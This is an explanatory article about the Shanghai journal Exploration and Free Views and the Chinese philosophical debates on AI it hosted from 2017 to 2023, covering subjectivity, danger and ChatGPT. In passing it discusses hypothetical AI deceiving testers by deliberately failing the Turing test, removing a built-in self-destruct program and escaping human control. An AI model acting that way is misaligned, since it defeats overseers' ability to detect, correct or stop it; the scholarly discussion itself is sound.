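# Exploration and Free Views (探索与争鸣): A Shanghai Journal and Its Debates on Artificial Intelligence

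## The journal, its publisher and how it stages debates

*Exploration and Free Views* (探索与争鸣, *Tansuo yu Zhengming*) is a monthly Chinese journal of philosophy and social science (ISSN 1004-2229) that first appeared in 1985. Its publisher is the Shanghai Federation of Social Science Associations, an umbrella body for the city's scholarly societies. Since 2017, philosophers and social scientists have used the journal to argue about artificial intelligence, including whether AI is dangerous, whether a machine can be a subject, and what ChatGPT changed. The articles are signed and express their writers' views, not those of the journal, the federation or China as a whole.

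The English title is a loose translation. *Zhengming* (争鸣) combines the characters for "contend" and "the cry of a bird", and means open scholarly disagreement. "Contention" is closer than "free views", because people can give their views freely without discussing the same thing or disagreeing with one another.

### The federation, the Party and the city

The federation began in March 1958 under the leadership of the Shanghai committee of the Chinese Communist Party, according to Academic Monthly, a slightly older journal that became the federation's organ. *English website to enhance academic exchanges*, from the English-language Shanghai news outlet SHINE, describes it as a "non-governmental academic institution". The Shanghai Federation of Social Science Associations' own budget for 2026, *上海市2026年市级部门预算*, describes it as an academic "mass organisation" under the leadership of the city's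 Party committee. "Mass organisation" is the Chinese term for bodies such as the official trade unions and the women's federation, which stand outside the ministries but answer to the Party. "Non-governmental" is therefore true only in a narrow sense, and the federation's funding makes even that questionable. Of the 94.64 million yuan it expects to receive in 2026, 76.57 million, about four fifths, comes from the city's public funds.

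According to the same budget, the federation supervises Shanghai's learned societies and private research institutes in philosophy and social science, advises policymakers, awards prizes, publishes books and periodicals, and represents scholars' interests. It therefore oversees the societies where many of the city's scholars meet and also publishes a journal in which they argue. The budget has no separate line for *Exploration and Free Views*, so it is harder to tell how much public money the journal receives.

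### A hundred schools and four principles

The word *zhengming* in the journal's title comes from the second half of the political slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom, let a hundred schools of thought contend", which Chinese writers shorten to the "Double Hundred" policy (双百方针). Luo Pinghan (2005), in *「雙百」方針1957年被中斷的原因*, an article on why the policy broke off in 1957, traces the two halves to separate origins. Mao Zedong wrote the line about flowers in 1951 as an inscription for an opera institute. He gave the line about schools in 1953, when the head of a new committee on Chinese history asked him what policy historians should follow.

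Mao joined the two halves of the slogan in April 1956, at an enlarged meeting of the Party's Politburo, after the head of the propaganda department had reported on problems in the arts and scholarship. The flowers stood for art and the contending schools for scholarship. He cited as a precedent the rival schools of the Spring and Autumn and Warring States periods, more than two thousand years earlier. Mao told the meeting that different kinds of scholarship could each have their say, that nobody should use one to crush all the rest, and that if what a person says is true, more and more people will come to believe it. A liberal might defend open argument in much the same way. But the Double Hundred policy lasted about a year, which Luo attributes in part to disagreement about it inside the Party. In 1957 the Party took back the permission it had given and launched the Anti-Rightist Campaign,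 which punished many of the people who had spoken up.

Deng Xiaoping set out the Four Cardinal Principles in 1979 to limit the political discussion that had opened up after Mao's death. They require people to uphold the socialist road, the people's democratic dictatorship, the leadership of the Communist Party, and Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought.

The journal's stated purpose joins the two. Oriprobe, a supplier of Chinese periodicals, gives a machine translation of it in the catalogue entry *Exploration and Free Views*. The journal is to implement the Double Hundred policy "for the purpose of upholding the four cardinal principles", and to encourage different views to contend. The grammar of a machine translation is weak evidence, and the original may simply have listed the two commitments side by side. The entry is also old, since its list of issues stops at 2015.

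Scholars may disagree about anything that doesn't challenge the four principles, which leaves a lot of room for debate about AI. One author can argue that superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) would escape human control, and a colleague can call this a fairy tale, without either of them challenging the Party's leadership or the socialist system. The limit would apply to arguments such as that one-party rule makes AI more dangerous, or that no ruling party should have powerful AI at its disposal. If such arguments are missing from the journal, their absence is weak evidence of what its authors think.

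The third issue of 2005 shows both commitments. Its first two articles, as listed in Oriprobe's *Exploration and Free Views* (2005), are on building a "harmonious society", the leadership's slogan at the time. A few pages later, Yao Xinyong takes two pages to discuss with two named professors how readers should place the Soviet novel *How the Steel Was Tempered*. "A discussion with Prof. X" is the standard polite title in Chinese journals for an article arguing that Professor X is mistaken. The official theme gets more pages than this dispute.

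### Duan Gang's complaint

When the journal turned thirty in 2015, Duan Gang, the president and editor-in-chief of the weekly *Social Sciences Weekly* (社会科学报), wrote an only partly complimentary essay about it in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*. Duan argued that scholarship advances through contention, and that Marx would not have written *The Poverty of Philosophy* without Proudhon's *The Philosophy of Poverty* to dispute. He thought Chinese academic life had too little of this kind of argument. Scholars were either pleasant to one another or traded abuse that had nothing to do with scholarship, and those who had to disagree offered opinions that hurt nobody.

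Duan blames three outside pressures. Some people attach ideological labels to their opponents to defeat them. Academic bosses and officials use their power to collect scholarly rewards for themselves. Some scholars take positions they do not believe in for money. Duan's remedy is first to restrain these pressures through institutional rules, with better manners among scholars to follow. Duan objects to people who distort and stretch ideology to attack a rival, but does not address whether ideology should limit scholarship at all.

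The essay also lays down four rules for a proper dispute:

- The parties must share the premises of the question.
- They must speak the same scholarly language.
- They must define their concepts beforehand and not swap them on the way.
- They should aim to put their own reasoning in order, not to win, since the process matters more than the result.

Duan adds that contention belongs inside the scholarly community, and that only members have the right to take part.

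These rules would make arguments tidier, but not obviously better. Many worthwhile disputes are about premises. Two people who disagree about whether a machine can be a subject usually also disagree about what a subject is, and under a strict reading of the first rule they could never begin their debate. The membership condition is also awkward for a topic like AI, because the people who build the systems mostly belong to other communities and speak another language. The fourth rule is also in some tension with Duan's own statement that the purpose of contention is to find the truth.

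The complaint itself is harder to dismiss, and it is directly relevant to a journal with "contention" in its name. Editors can print ten essays on one question without any author disputing what another has written. Such a collection shows the politeness that Duan describes, even though it looks like a debate. Readers of the AI articles can check for this fairly easily by seeing whether each author says whose claim is wrong and why.

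### Roundtables, columns and single articles

The journal's editors have ways of getting people to answer one another, as a debate unrelated to AI shows. In the tenth issue of 2019, the literary theorist Zhang Jiang published an article on whether the interpretation of a text has limits, drawing on the number pi and the normal distribution. From the first issue of 2020, the editors ran a year-long column on building a Chinese theory of interpretation and invited scholars to argue over the basic concepts. In the December issue, under the heading "Contention", eight of them discussed the matter in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), *视域融合、形式建构与阐释的当下性*. There Zhang restated his position in a form that others could challenge. He argued that the meaning of a text is finite, because if one text could hold unlimited meaning, nobody would need to write new ones. Whether *interpretation* is open, he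 said, is a separate question that people often confuse with this one.

The journal has covered AI in roundtables, a themed issue, part of a special issue for young scholars, and single articles. A roundtable (圆桌) is a set of short signed essays on one question in a single issue, such as the one on ChatGPT in May 2023. The editors can use this format to publish many positions quickly, while a subject is fresh, but a short essay leaves little room for objections, and contributors may not have seen one another's essays. Single articles are slower, but they usually give an author space to define terms and work through a full argument.

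The journal also holds a national forum for young scholars. The second opened in Shanghai in November 2022, jointly with a new forum of the federation, on the theme of China and the world in a time of great change. Xu Yang (2022), reporting for *Wenhui Daily*, quotes the journal's editor-in-chief, Ye Zhudi, praising scholarship with a "sense of the future". Ye meant work that addresses a clear problem, draws on experience of life and shows concern for human civilisation. An editor who values such work would understandably make room for AI.

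Most of the journal's contributors on AI are philosophers and social scientists, and few build AI systems, so their articles deal with concepts, history and social consequences much more than experiments. Duan, the head of another Shanghai periodical, calls the journal quite influential in academic circles. An anniversary compliment is weak evidence, but the speakers at the 2022 event also suggest that the journal has influence, since they included professors from Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of the country's leading universities.

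### Subject or tool

Much of the argument about AI in the journal depends on the word *zhutixing* (主体性), or subjectivity. Here it means being a subject that thinks, wills and can bear responsibility, not merely an object that others use. It does not mean bias or personal taste, as "subjective" suggests in everyday English. On the opposing tool view, an AI system is only an instrument, and its purposes and rules come from people.

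When a passenger asks a self-driving car to go to the railway station, the car chooses the lane, the speed and when to brake. *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (2026), an interview with two Chinese AI specialists in People's Daily Overseas Edition, presents the tool view of this arrangement, in which the person points out the direction and the AI carries out the operation. If the car hits a cyclist, the tool view places the blame with the passenger, the owner or the manufacturer. Calling the car a subject would mean saying that it wants to get to the station, or could decline to go for its own reasons, and that the car itself could be to blame.

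The view that AI is a tool also appears in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a Party theory magazine. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published there, Yang Jianlei (2026) writes that people should stop telling myths about AI as a "quasi-subject". Yang calls it a new instrument of production, with no consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility of its own. Yet the same article says that industrial machines have developed from tools that passively execute into agents that perceive, decide and actively collaborate. The two statements are compatible if "agent" describes only how the machine behaves, but they show how hard it has become to describe current systems simply as tools.

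Zhang Min, a professor of Marxism at Jilin University, argues that AI is a tool in *人工智能“技术自主性”的三重审思* (2026), a Guangming Daily essay on whether AI is autonomous. Organisations set an AI system's goals and the standards for judging it. Its training data are products of particular historical conditions and power relations, and its progress depends on chips, computing power and the rest of society's material production. So its apparent autonomy depends on control by others. Zhang grants that AI has some independence, since a recommendation system adapts to its users and so shapes what they like. But the system is still not a knowing subject, because it has no unified self-consciousness, no "I think" accompanying its operations, and it handles the syntax of language without the meaning.

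The part about goals and data is weaker than it seems, because people also take many of their aims from institutions, learn from a record shaped by history and power, and rely on what society produces. If such reliance were disqualifying, few humans would qualify. The argument therefore depends on consciousness and meaning, for which philosophers have not agreed on a test.

It also helps to keep the parts of subjectivity separate. A company can owe damages without having a mind, and a dog has desires although no court will try it. When two authors ask whether AI can be a subject, one may be asking about minds and the other about law and blame, so they can give opposite answers without contradicting each other.

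Whether people can control a system, meaning make it do what they intend and stop it, is a separate question from whether it is a tool. A car whose brakes have failed is still a tool. In the People's Daily Overseas Edition interview, Li Dehao, who runs a digital industry institute in Guangdong, points to businesses that give AI agents standing goals, such as earning revenue continuously. On the tool view, a person chose that goal and remains responsible for it, even if they can no longer stop the agent.

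## Debates before ChatGPT, 2017 to 2022: danger, ethics and whether AI can be a subject

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player, three games to none. Go has long been a symbol of the highest intellect in East Asia, and the result made many people in China wonder what else AI might beat them at. *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报, 2017), a Chinese science magazine, described opinion on whether AI threatens humanity as polarized.

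The other impetus came from the government. In a plan dated 8 July 2017, China's State Council, or cabinet, treated laws and ethical norms as a safeguard for its AI strategy. Hou Naizhen (2022) reports that the word "ethics" appears about fifteen times in the plan and that many papers followed from the second half of 2017. Hou's *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* surveys Chinese work on AI ethics between July 2017 and January 2021 for Japanese readers. Scholars who wrote about the dangers of AI were therefore working on a subject that the state had put on the agenda in its plan for developing the technology.

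*Exploration and Free Views* published a pair of articles on AI in August 2022, one of which argues that much of the fear of AI is needless. Serious defenders of that fear included Jiang Xiaoyuan, a Shanghai historian of science.

### Jiang Xiaoyuan's tiger

Jiang, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was already worried about AI before AlphaGo played Lee. *Science & Technology Review* (2015) quoted Jiang as saying that moving from the narrow AI of the time to "strong" AI, with roughly human abilities, might take decades, but that moving from there to superintelligence could take as little as two years. Jiang thought people would begin to lose control at the strong stage and would lose it completely afterwards, and used the film *Lucy*, about a woman whose mental powers grow explosively, as an illustration.

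On 8 July 2017, the date on the government's plan, Jiang took part in a public debate before about 300 people. The newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, not the journal, organised it. The other speakers were Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, Lin Longnian, a brain researcher at East China Normal University, and Yu Hai, a Fudan sociologist who led the discussion. The newspaper's record, *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (2017), shows participants telling each other that they were wrong.

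Jiang began with AI specialists' reassurance that new technology creates new jobs as it destroys old ones. The same specialists predict that AI will be able to do more than 90 per cent of all jobs. Jiang asked whether the new jobs would be among that 90 per cent, in which case the reassurance fails. Jiang concluded that mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and that AI would eventually destroy humanity.

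The last step is the weakest, because unemployed people might riot or bring down a government, but neither event gives a machine the means or a reason to kill anyone. Jiang made a more modest case that did not depend on superintelligence. Speaking to a personnel manager whose solar-panel workshop had gone from more than 300 workers to 80, Jiang said that people with no work could spend unlimited time building up grievances, and that no society had prepared for that. *Wenhui Daily* (2017) printed the exchange the next day with Wei's lecture. Jiang also thought that local governments should not encourage factories to buy robots merely to cut costs.

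Jiang's better-known argument compares AI to a tiger cub whose keepers say it is small and a long way from eating people. Jiang thought it more reasonable to consider the danger first and then decide whether to raise a tiger at all. The comparison assumes that AI will grow dangerous as predictably as a tiger cub does, which nobody knows. This uncertainty weakens Jiang's assumption more than the advice to consider the danger first, because not knowing what AI will become is hardly a reason to develop it.

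In reply, Wei conceded that while a risk is small or still controllable, researchers think mostly about whether something is technically challenging or feasible. Wei gave the example of a self-driving car whose camera confuses traffic lights with other red and green objects in the street. A designer could give every crossing a network address so that the car could look up the state of the light online. Anyone who hacked the site could then change the signal and cause a crash, but the designer would still want to try the idea because it was new.

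Lin's stronger reply was that if China stopped, American and British scientists would carry on, and China would return to the weakness of a century ago, when stronger countries could beat it at will. Jiang accepted this. Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to look into the atomic bomb because Nazi Germany might build one, and late in life he signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. Jiang counted AI among the disputed technologies that a country now has no choice but to develop, and said that China should approach military AI in the spirit in which it had built its own nuclear bombs and satellite.

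This concession undercuts much of Jiang's tiger argument. Advice to think before raising a tiger is of little use to one country whose rivals are all raising them. The countries would need to agree on a limit. Wei came closest of anyone on the panel to proposing one, suggesting legislation like that on cloning, with research stopping short of human consciousness. Jiang added that a malicious AI might avoid alarming anyone by deliberately failing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. If so, a law that relied on a machine's behaviour to detect consciousness would miss the machines that matter most. Lin, who spoke next, expected conscious robots to become a major field in which every country would invest heavily.

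Yu thought the whole danger depended on consciousness. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had just predicted in Beijing that inorganic beings would replace organic ones, though he also held that machines so far are intelligent but not conscious. Yu found this inconsistent, because machines would have to be conscious for the prediction to come true. But AlphaGo beat Ke without wanting to win, and a system that pursues a goal well can do damage whether or not it experiences anything. Someone can therefore deny that AI will ever be a subject and still share Jiang's fear.

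Wei's lecture also offered the reassurance that AI was still not very capable. In June 2017 a computer in Chengdu had scored 105 points on the mathematics paper of the national university entrance examination. Wei said it missed full marks because many of the questions were in words, and predicted that a computer would break down if given an old schoolroom puzzle in its original wording: a cage of chickens and rabbits has 10 heads and 30 legs, so how many of each are there? Language models now solve such puzzles routinely, so this part of the reply to Jiang no longer holds. Wei's explanation of AlphaGo has held up better. Go has a regular board, clear rules and a large stock of well-formatted past games, and success there did not guarantee success where those conditions were missing.

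### Present machines and future machines

The Wenhui speakers moved freely between the machines of 2017 and imagined ones. Hou separates the question of whether present AI has subjectivity from the question of what would follow if future AI had it. None of the works in Hou's references appeared in *Exploration and Free Views*. Hou chose notable discussions and did not try to be complete, so this absence is weak evidence of the journal's importance or unimportance, but it shows that much of the Chinese argument took place elsewhere.

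Most of the philosophers in the survey say that present AI is not a subject, though for different reasons. Duan Weiwen argued in 2017 that AI imitates the functions of a subject but has no will, self-consciousness or freedom, and called it a "quasi-subject". Duan cared more about what this means for blame. The people who design an AI system and the people who control it stand between the system and its ordinary user, and Duan wanted to separate the designers' responsibility from the controllers'. For example, if a self-driving car hit a cyclist, a court would ask whether the fault lay in the braking software or with the company that sent the car out in fog.

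Liu Yong'an (2021) relied on phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be a given creature. Liu argued that AI has no living body to produce such consciousness, and that outsiders can only observe how a machine functions. The second point doesn't distinguish machines from people, since outsiders can only observe other people's behaviour too. The argument therefore depends on the claim that consciousness requires a living body, which a believer in machine minds would deny.

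Wu Tongli (2020) took the opposite side, arguing that an AI has real autonomy and should count as a moral subject if it judges a situation independently and adjusts its rules to reach a decision. Wu requires only this way of deciding, not the experience that Liu requires, so the two could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is a moral subject. Dai Yibin (2020) held a position between theirs, in which a robot without mental states cannot act morally or immorally, but people might still have obligations to it. Dai limited these obligations to cases such as a care robot that has mastered language and actively engages with an old person, or a machine to which someone has become attached.

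The survey also covers an ethical dispute over JeeLoo Liu's proposed rules for robots, which are based on three Confucian virtues and appeared in a paper published in Chinese in 2018. Loyalty comes first and requires a robot to carry out its assigned role. In the trolley problem, a robot driving the runaway trolley would switch tracks and kill one person to save five, because driving is its job, while a robot bystander would do nothing. Fang Xudong objected in 2020 that such a robot would be morally indifferent, and contrasted it with the Confucian classic *Mencius*, where anyone who sees a small child about to fall into a well feels alarm and pity. Fang added that a machine confined so strictly to its role would be just a machine, with no intelligence, though people who hold the tool view would find the rules attractive for that reason.

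The best-known essay on future AI in the survey is by Zhao Tingyang, published in *Philosophical Trends* (哲学动态) in 2018. Zhao held that a superintelligence able to invent languages and reflect on its own whole system would be like a god and would end humanity's place in the world, so people should build a self-destruct program into AI. Qin Zizhong, in *人工智能的心智及其限度*, objected that Zhao had defined human self-consciousness without showing how an AI would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. This objection also matters for Zhao's remedy, because without a test nobody would know when to use the self-destruct program. An AI that could reflect on its whole system might also find the program and remove it.

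Wang Tian'en (2020) doubted that people could solve the problem by giving AI human values, since they cannot agree on which values to give. Wang hoped that a future superintelligence would help with this. But this leads back to the original difficulty, because people would have to trust the superintelligence before it had the values that would make it trustworthy.

Peng Guoxiang (2020) objected to starting from the view that AI is a threat, because doing so rules out the possibility that a conscious AI might become a friend. Drawing on the old Chinese idea that all things form one body, Peng argued that people should not treat AI merely as a tool under their control. Peng is right that a conscious machine need not be hostile, but whether it was friendly would depend on how people had built it, and a change in human attitudes would not be enough to make it so.

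Cheng Sumei, a philosopher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, has since shifted the question from machines to people. In *智能革命对人性的深度拷问* (2024), Cheng argued that autonomous, adaptive machines have changed work so much that people must reconsider what they mean by freedom, labour and success. In *Ethical Challenges and Risks Caused by the Intelligence Revolution* (2024), Cheng also warned of algorithms that subtly persuade and manipulate people. Cheng went further in *论智能时代科技与哲学的共同重生* (2025), arguing that AI is eroding the foundations of traditional philosophy, that philosophy needs a new paradigm, and that technology cannot advance without philosophy to give it values. Cheng also argued that people should stop thinking in opposite poles, which would presumably include "subject or tool".

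The step from changed work to ruined foundations is large. Philosophers argued about leisure and the good life long before there were factories, and people who lose their jobs to machines may need those arguments more than before. Cheng's earlier, narrower claim is easier to defend, because someone who has always measured success by a career does have to rethink what success means if careers disappear.

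### Xu Yingjin on films and fear

The two articles in the August 2022 issue of *Exploration and Free Views* belong to the column on Chinese theories of interpretation that grew out of Zhang Jiang's work. In the first, *阐释的偏差* (2022), the Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin argues that films have misinterpreted AI to the public and caused needless hope and panic.

Xu's explanation is that drama needs characters with whom an audience can sympathise. Science fiction should also convey some science, but the science of AI is mathematical, and audiences will not sit through even a short explanation of convolutional neural networks. Film-makers therefore leave out the algorithms and turn the robot into a character. Viewers readily attribute a mind to it, as people do to anything that looks slightly human.

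Xu thinks the same habit affects the news. In 2017, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a face modelled on Audrey Hepburn's, although Sophia was a combination of speech recognition, a chatbot and a synthetic voice. AlphaGo had no face, but viewers of the live broadcast could watch Ke Jie's face, and so felt that he was fighting somebody.

Xu then turns to the all-seeing machine that oppresses humanity, such as VIKI in the film *I, Robot*, which calculates that some people must die for the good of the rest. VIKI has divided the world's resources by the number of consumers. Xu points out that people also produce, that ageing populations may shrink, and that people belong to families and nations whose claims conflict. No neutral calculation can settle those conflicts, so a machine that took them into account would have to take sides. This is a good criticism of VIKI's reasoning,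 but it doesn't show that VIKI is harmless, since a powerful system that acts on a crude calculation is one of the things people fear.

This criticism rests on a broader claim that AI gets its knowledge from people and so cannot exceed the present limit of human wisdom. AlphaGo is hard to reconcile with that claim. As Xu notes, it trained by playing tens of thousands of games against itself, and it then beat the best players it might have learned from. Xu can answer that winning is clearly defined in Go, while ethics has no agreed standard. That is a fair reply, but it means the limit applies only to questions where people have no agreed way to recognise a better answer.

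Xu argues that commanders would still choose the area and possible targets for automatic weapons, that the weapons would mostly destroy equipment, and that people would die because they happened to be operating it. Xu admits that such weapons could give some countries too great an advantage, but sees this as a problem between human groups. Xu also finds it hard to imagine that any organisation would want to develop an automatic weapon entirely outside human control. But a weapon could escape human control without anyone wanting it to, as in Wei's example of a crash that the designer did not want.

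In the article, Xu criticises film-makers, journalists and the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Although it appeared under the heading "Contention", Xu does not challenge Jiang, Zhao or any other Chinese scholar who had argued that AI is dangerous. Jiang's use of *Lucy* would have been easier to criticise than Zhao's argument, which does not depend on a robot with a face.

The companion article, by Yan Kunru, implies a different reason for public unease. According to its English abstract, the opacity of AI systems weakens users' trust and makes safety and reliability hard to ensure, so researchers need to reveal the causes of a system's behavior. If Yan is right, more accurate films would relieve only part of the fear. Yan also calls opacity an inherent attribute of AI systems, which raises the question of how much any explanation could reveal.

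Xu's remaining claim was about language and feeling. Xu wrote that language programs depended on huge quantities of text and coped badly with dialects and personal turns of phrase, so it would be hard to build anything like the talking operating system in the film *Her* with existing technology. Xu added that a robot that can recognise a happy face has never been happy for a single day. Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and fluent conversation with a machine became ordinary. This challenged Xu's claim about language but not the one about feeling, because a machine can talk well and feel nothing. In May 2023, Wang Xingfu (2023) asked in the journal, in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问*, whether AI might push humans off their throne.

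## The ChatGPT debate of 2023: tool, new kind of being, or loss of control

Wang Xingfu's question about the throne comes from the journal's May 2023 roundtable on ChatGPT. Wang Xingfu and another contributor, Wang Jinlin, teach philosophy at Fudan University, and both reject the idea that ChatGPT is just a convenient tool. Wang Xingfu mainly worries that people will lose control of such systems. Wang Jinlin thinks they are the first sign of a new kind of being that will change human nature. In February their colleague Xu Yingjin had made a more practical complaint in the journal, that ChatGPT would damage science by hiding who had contributed what.

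### Language outside the brain

Wang Xingfu argues that ChatGPT has broken the link between the human brain and natural language, the ordinary languages that people grow up speaking. In Wang's account, civilisation still rested on this link after modern transport had connected the planet and physics, chemistry and biology had reached into cells and atoms, because those advances changed the world around people without changing how they think.

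The argument depends on the limits of a project dating back to Leibniz, in which philosophers hoped to build an artificial language that would let machines reason as they do arithmetic. Symbolic logic was a partial success, but it dealt only with the logical relations between statements, not their content. People therefore had to choose between a precise notation with few uses and natural language, which they could not mechanise. With the GPT models, they no longer have to choose. A machine with a vast store of recorded knowledge can now take part in ordinary conversation, and Wang thinks machines may eventually converse with each other.

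Wang is right that something is new. People have kept language outside the brain for thousands of years by writing it down, but a book cannot compose a reply, as a language model can. It is less clear that the link between language and the brain has broken, because the models learned from text that people wrote.

Wang also makes a riskier claim about consciousness. Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer held that thinkers do not fully control their language, and that thoughts are expressed through language itself. Wang thinks this idea anticipated GPT and concludes that, going by appearances, GPT has a human-like consciousness. But people disagree about whether appearances are a good guide to consciousness, and a fluent chatbot may mislead them at least as easily as the robots in Xu's article on films.

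### From five harms to loss of control

Heidegger distinguished fear, which has a definite object, from dread, which has none. Wang Xingfu thinks that ChatGPT provokes both, and lists five harms that people can reasonably fear:

- It will destroy some trades as it creates others, and people who lose their work also lose the dignity of acting independently in it.
- It answers everyone who asks, but not everyone can get access to it, so it may widen the digital divide.
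- Students may learn faster with it, or come to depend on it and lose the will to learn.
- People who can talk to a machine may avoid one another, which would increase loneliness and weaken marriage, the family, religion and democratic politics.
- The machine may seem like a close friend with a character of its own, when that character is an illusion produced by a model trained on huge amounts of data.

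The first three are familiar from earlier machines. The last two depend on conversation, so a calculator or search engine would hardly cause them.

The dread concerns what GPT is and whether people can control it. Wang recalls Heidegger's alarm at the voice from a radio. Anyone can see how a windmill works, but taking a radio apart doesn't reveal how it produces a voice. GPT is even more opaque, because its own engineers cannot explain how its abilities arise.

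Wang thinks opacity matters because engineers who cannot explain a system cannot guarantee that it will follow every order. Opacity is not harmful in itself, since people also use their own brains without knowing how they work. The novelist Isaac Asimov proposed in 1942 that robots must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves if the first two rules allow it. Wang thinks GPT's harmfulness depends on the second rule. This argument leaves out misuse, because a perfectly obedient system would also help a murderer.

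Wang then argues that consciousness stops mattering once control is in doubt. GPT still needs a person to prompt it, but engineers could give it sensors and a robot's body, and Wang can imagine a world of AI with no people in it. If GPT, usually regarded as a thing, comes to do everything people can do and much that they cannot, Wang sees no point in arguing about whether it is a subject. Wang cares instead about whether people have made something that can escape their control completely. This is a good reason to reject Yu Hai's claim in the 2017 debate that the whole danger depended on consciousness. Consciousness still matters for other questions, such as whether switching a machine off would wrong it.

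### Cutting the fuse or redesigning the machine

Wang Xingfu offers two models of what to do. The first comes from the German critic Walter Benjamin, who described an angel of history that wants to stop and repair the wreckage of the past, but a storm called progress blows it backwards into the future. Benjamin also wrote that someone must cut a burning fuse before the spark reaches the dynamite. Wang adds that progress needs time to continue without a break, while catastrophe comes unexpectedly. He argues that people must stay alert because nobody knows whether GPT is close to the critical point.

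The second model comes from Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who sees technology as something people can contest, not as fate. In his view, designers set a technology's goals but users can alter it, and the people it will affect should have a say in planning and building it. His methods include debate between interest groups, public participation in design, and reinvention by users. Wang says people would have to adapt this programme to GPT and to present social conditions, but does not say how.

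Wang sees no absolute conflict between the two models and would choose between them case by case. That would require knowing how close the critical point is, and Wang says nobody knows. Wang also does not say who would cut the fuse, and any country that tried would face the problem Lin Longnian raised in 2017, that its rivals would carry on.

Others discussed the same difficulty that month. Wenhui Daily (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, now considered the risk from AI serious and fairly near, but thought it naive to suppose that development could stop. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University described the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and afterwards find it too late or too expensive to act. As a reassuring example, Liang cited cars, which had brakes before they went on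 sale in large numbers and were still gaining safety features such as airbags a century later. But Liang admitted that generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk might become a real one within weeks.

Feenberg's approach, like the history of the car, depends on people surviving a design's failures so that they can correct it. It therefore suits the five harms much better than it suits a system that escapes control. The public could also use it to decide in advance who may order an emergency stop and on what evidence.

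### Wang Jinlin's new being

Even ChatGPT's critics usually treated it as a tool. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought it could describe and predict but not explain, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thought chatbots were at most very interesting tools. In *“诸神之战”* ("War of the Gods"), Wang Jinlin (2023) remarks that ChatGPT would reply modestly to these opinions, saying that it is only a language model and that users should check its answers. Wang thinks anyone who fully accepts this has fallen into a trap.

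The case against the tool view begins with Wang's claim that the way people produce knowledge shapes what they are, so if machines start producing knowledge, human nature changes too. Even if ChatGPT only rearranges existing text according to statistics, Wang argues, doing so on this scale is a new way of producing knowledge, and Wang calls the result "synthetic knowledge". As evidence, Wang cites ChatGPT's own account of how it works, in which generating knowledge is one of five steps. That is poor evidence, since a language model's description of itself is just more generated text. Zhang Yaoming's article on AI and academic journals, *AI 與學術期刊* (2025), gives better examples in AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures and AI-assisted proofs of theorems.

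Language matters even more to Wang, who follows Heidegger in thinking that it makes people what they are. Wang compares people's adoption of phrases generated by ChatGPT to edited genes entering the human gene pool. Natural language might become more efficient but less rich. Wang considers language models more troubling than nuclear weapons because they can change people without causing the alarm that a bomb does. Researchers could test part of this by comparing how people wrote before and after ChatGPT, but Wang does not do so.

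Wang's last argument compares AI with God. In the Middle Ages, Wang writes, people projected their own powers onto God in a perfected form, and in modern times they were able to take them back because God was only an idea. Now they are giving thought, perception and decision to AI, and these may be much harder to reclaim because AI acts in the world. The comparison only works for readers who agree that God was a human projection, but Wang's worry doesn't depend on theology, since a company that has handed its decisions to software and dismissed the people who used to make them will find it hard to go back.

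These arguments show that ChatGPT may change people profoundly, but not that it is a new being. Wang borrows Marx's image of a "general illumination" in whose light everything else looks different. Marx used it for the kind of production that dominates a society, which is a human arrangement. Liu Fangxi (2025), in *自动社会机械大脑*, uses Marx to defend something close to the tool view. Liu calls writing a "symbolic brain", which holds society's intelligence but cannot generate more by itself, and the computer a "mechanical brain", which can. On this account, machine intelligence is still the social intelligence of human beings, and it is a mistake to see it as a non-human power. Liu can explain much of what impresses Wang Jinlin without a new being. But people can't necessarily control a power just because it comes from them, since markets consist entirely of human activity and nobody can steer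 them at will.

Wang Jinlin also criticises those calling for caution. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence, to give society time to understand it and developers time to align it with human values. Elon Musk and others had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Wang argues that both proposals still treat AI as a tool. According to Wang, the proposals may teach people how AI systems behave but not what they are, and cannot prevent the new being from arriving.

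The charge is unfair to the letter, which asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, a question nobody would ask about a tool. Someone who expects a new kind of being also has more reason to delay it than someone who expects a better tool. Wang proposes no other action, and if the arrival is inevitable, people can do little except try to understand it, which a pause would help them do.

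The essay contains the beginnings of a different answer. Wang fears that emotion, morality and creativity will decline as hand spinning did after the spinning machine, because calculation has become the ruling principle. People can resist that principle without halting any research. A school, for example, can keep valuing an essay that a pupil struggled to write, even though a machine could produce a smoother one.

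Wang Jinlin's later paper, *“生成式理性”* (2025), is more practical. It describes people and language models producing knowledge together, and holds that human experts are irreplaceable in evaluating what the models generate, a role that people seemed about to lose in the 2023 essay. Yang Qingfeng, also of Fudan, stays closer to the earlier position in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), denying that AI develops in an unbroken line from narrow systems to superintelligence and counting the change from tool to agent as one of the breaks.

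### Xu Yingjin on faces and credit

The February article, Xu Yingjin's *ChatGPT 时代我们的“脸面”何在* ("Where is our 'face' in the age of ChatGPT?", 2023), compares a face to both a door and a wall, because a face shows others some of what a person is thinking and hides the rest. The article draws on the Japanese philosopher Watsuji Tetsurō, who noticed that people imagine a face even for a stranger whose letter they are reading.

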